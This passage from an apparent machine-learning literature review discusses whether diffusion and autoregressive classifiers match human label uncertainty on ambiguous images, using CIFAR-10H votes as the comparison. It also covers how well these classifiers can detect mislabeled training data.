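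There is less evidence on naturally ambiguous images. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, report that text-to-image models used as classifiers make errors similar to those of people and can interpret certain visual illusions. These results are encouraging, but they do not show whether the models divide probability between two labels in the same proportions as people do.

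The human votes in CIFAR-10H would allow such a test. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) used these votes to separate ambiguous images from images that the model had learned poorly. The ambiguous images were mostly low-quality, while the poorly learned ones were mostly unusual, such as objects seen from odd angles. None of the studies of diffusion and autoregressive classifiers described here reports a comparison with these votes. Chang Ortega and colleagues made one in 2026, but with energy-based models trained partly as classifiers.

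These studies also do not test whether a diffusion or autoregressive classifier can find wrong labels in a dataset. Work on training diffusion models with noisy labels comes closest, but Kurucu and colleagues, for example, evaluate the generated images rather than how many wrong labels the model finds.

The score-based model's higher accuracy should make its posterior more useful for finding wrong labels. By the earlier calculation, a classifier with 95% accuracy would flag wrong labels with a precision of about 17% if they made up 1% of the dataset. But the joint likelihood is unlikely to work much better than it did for the flows, because Zimmermann and colleagues found that providing the label raised the likelihood only slightly.
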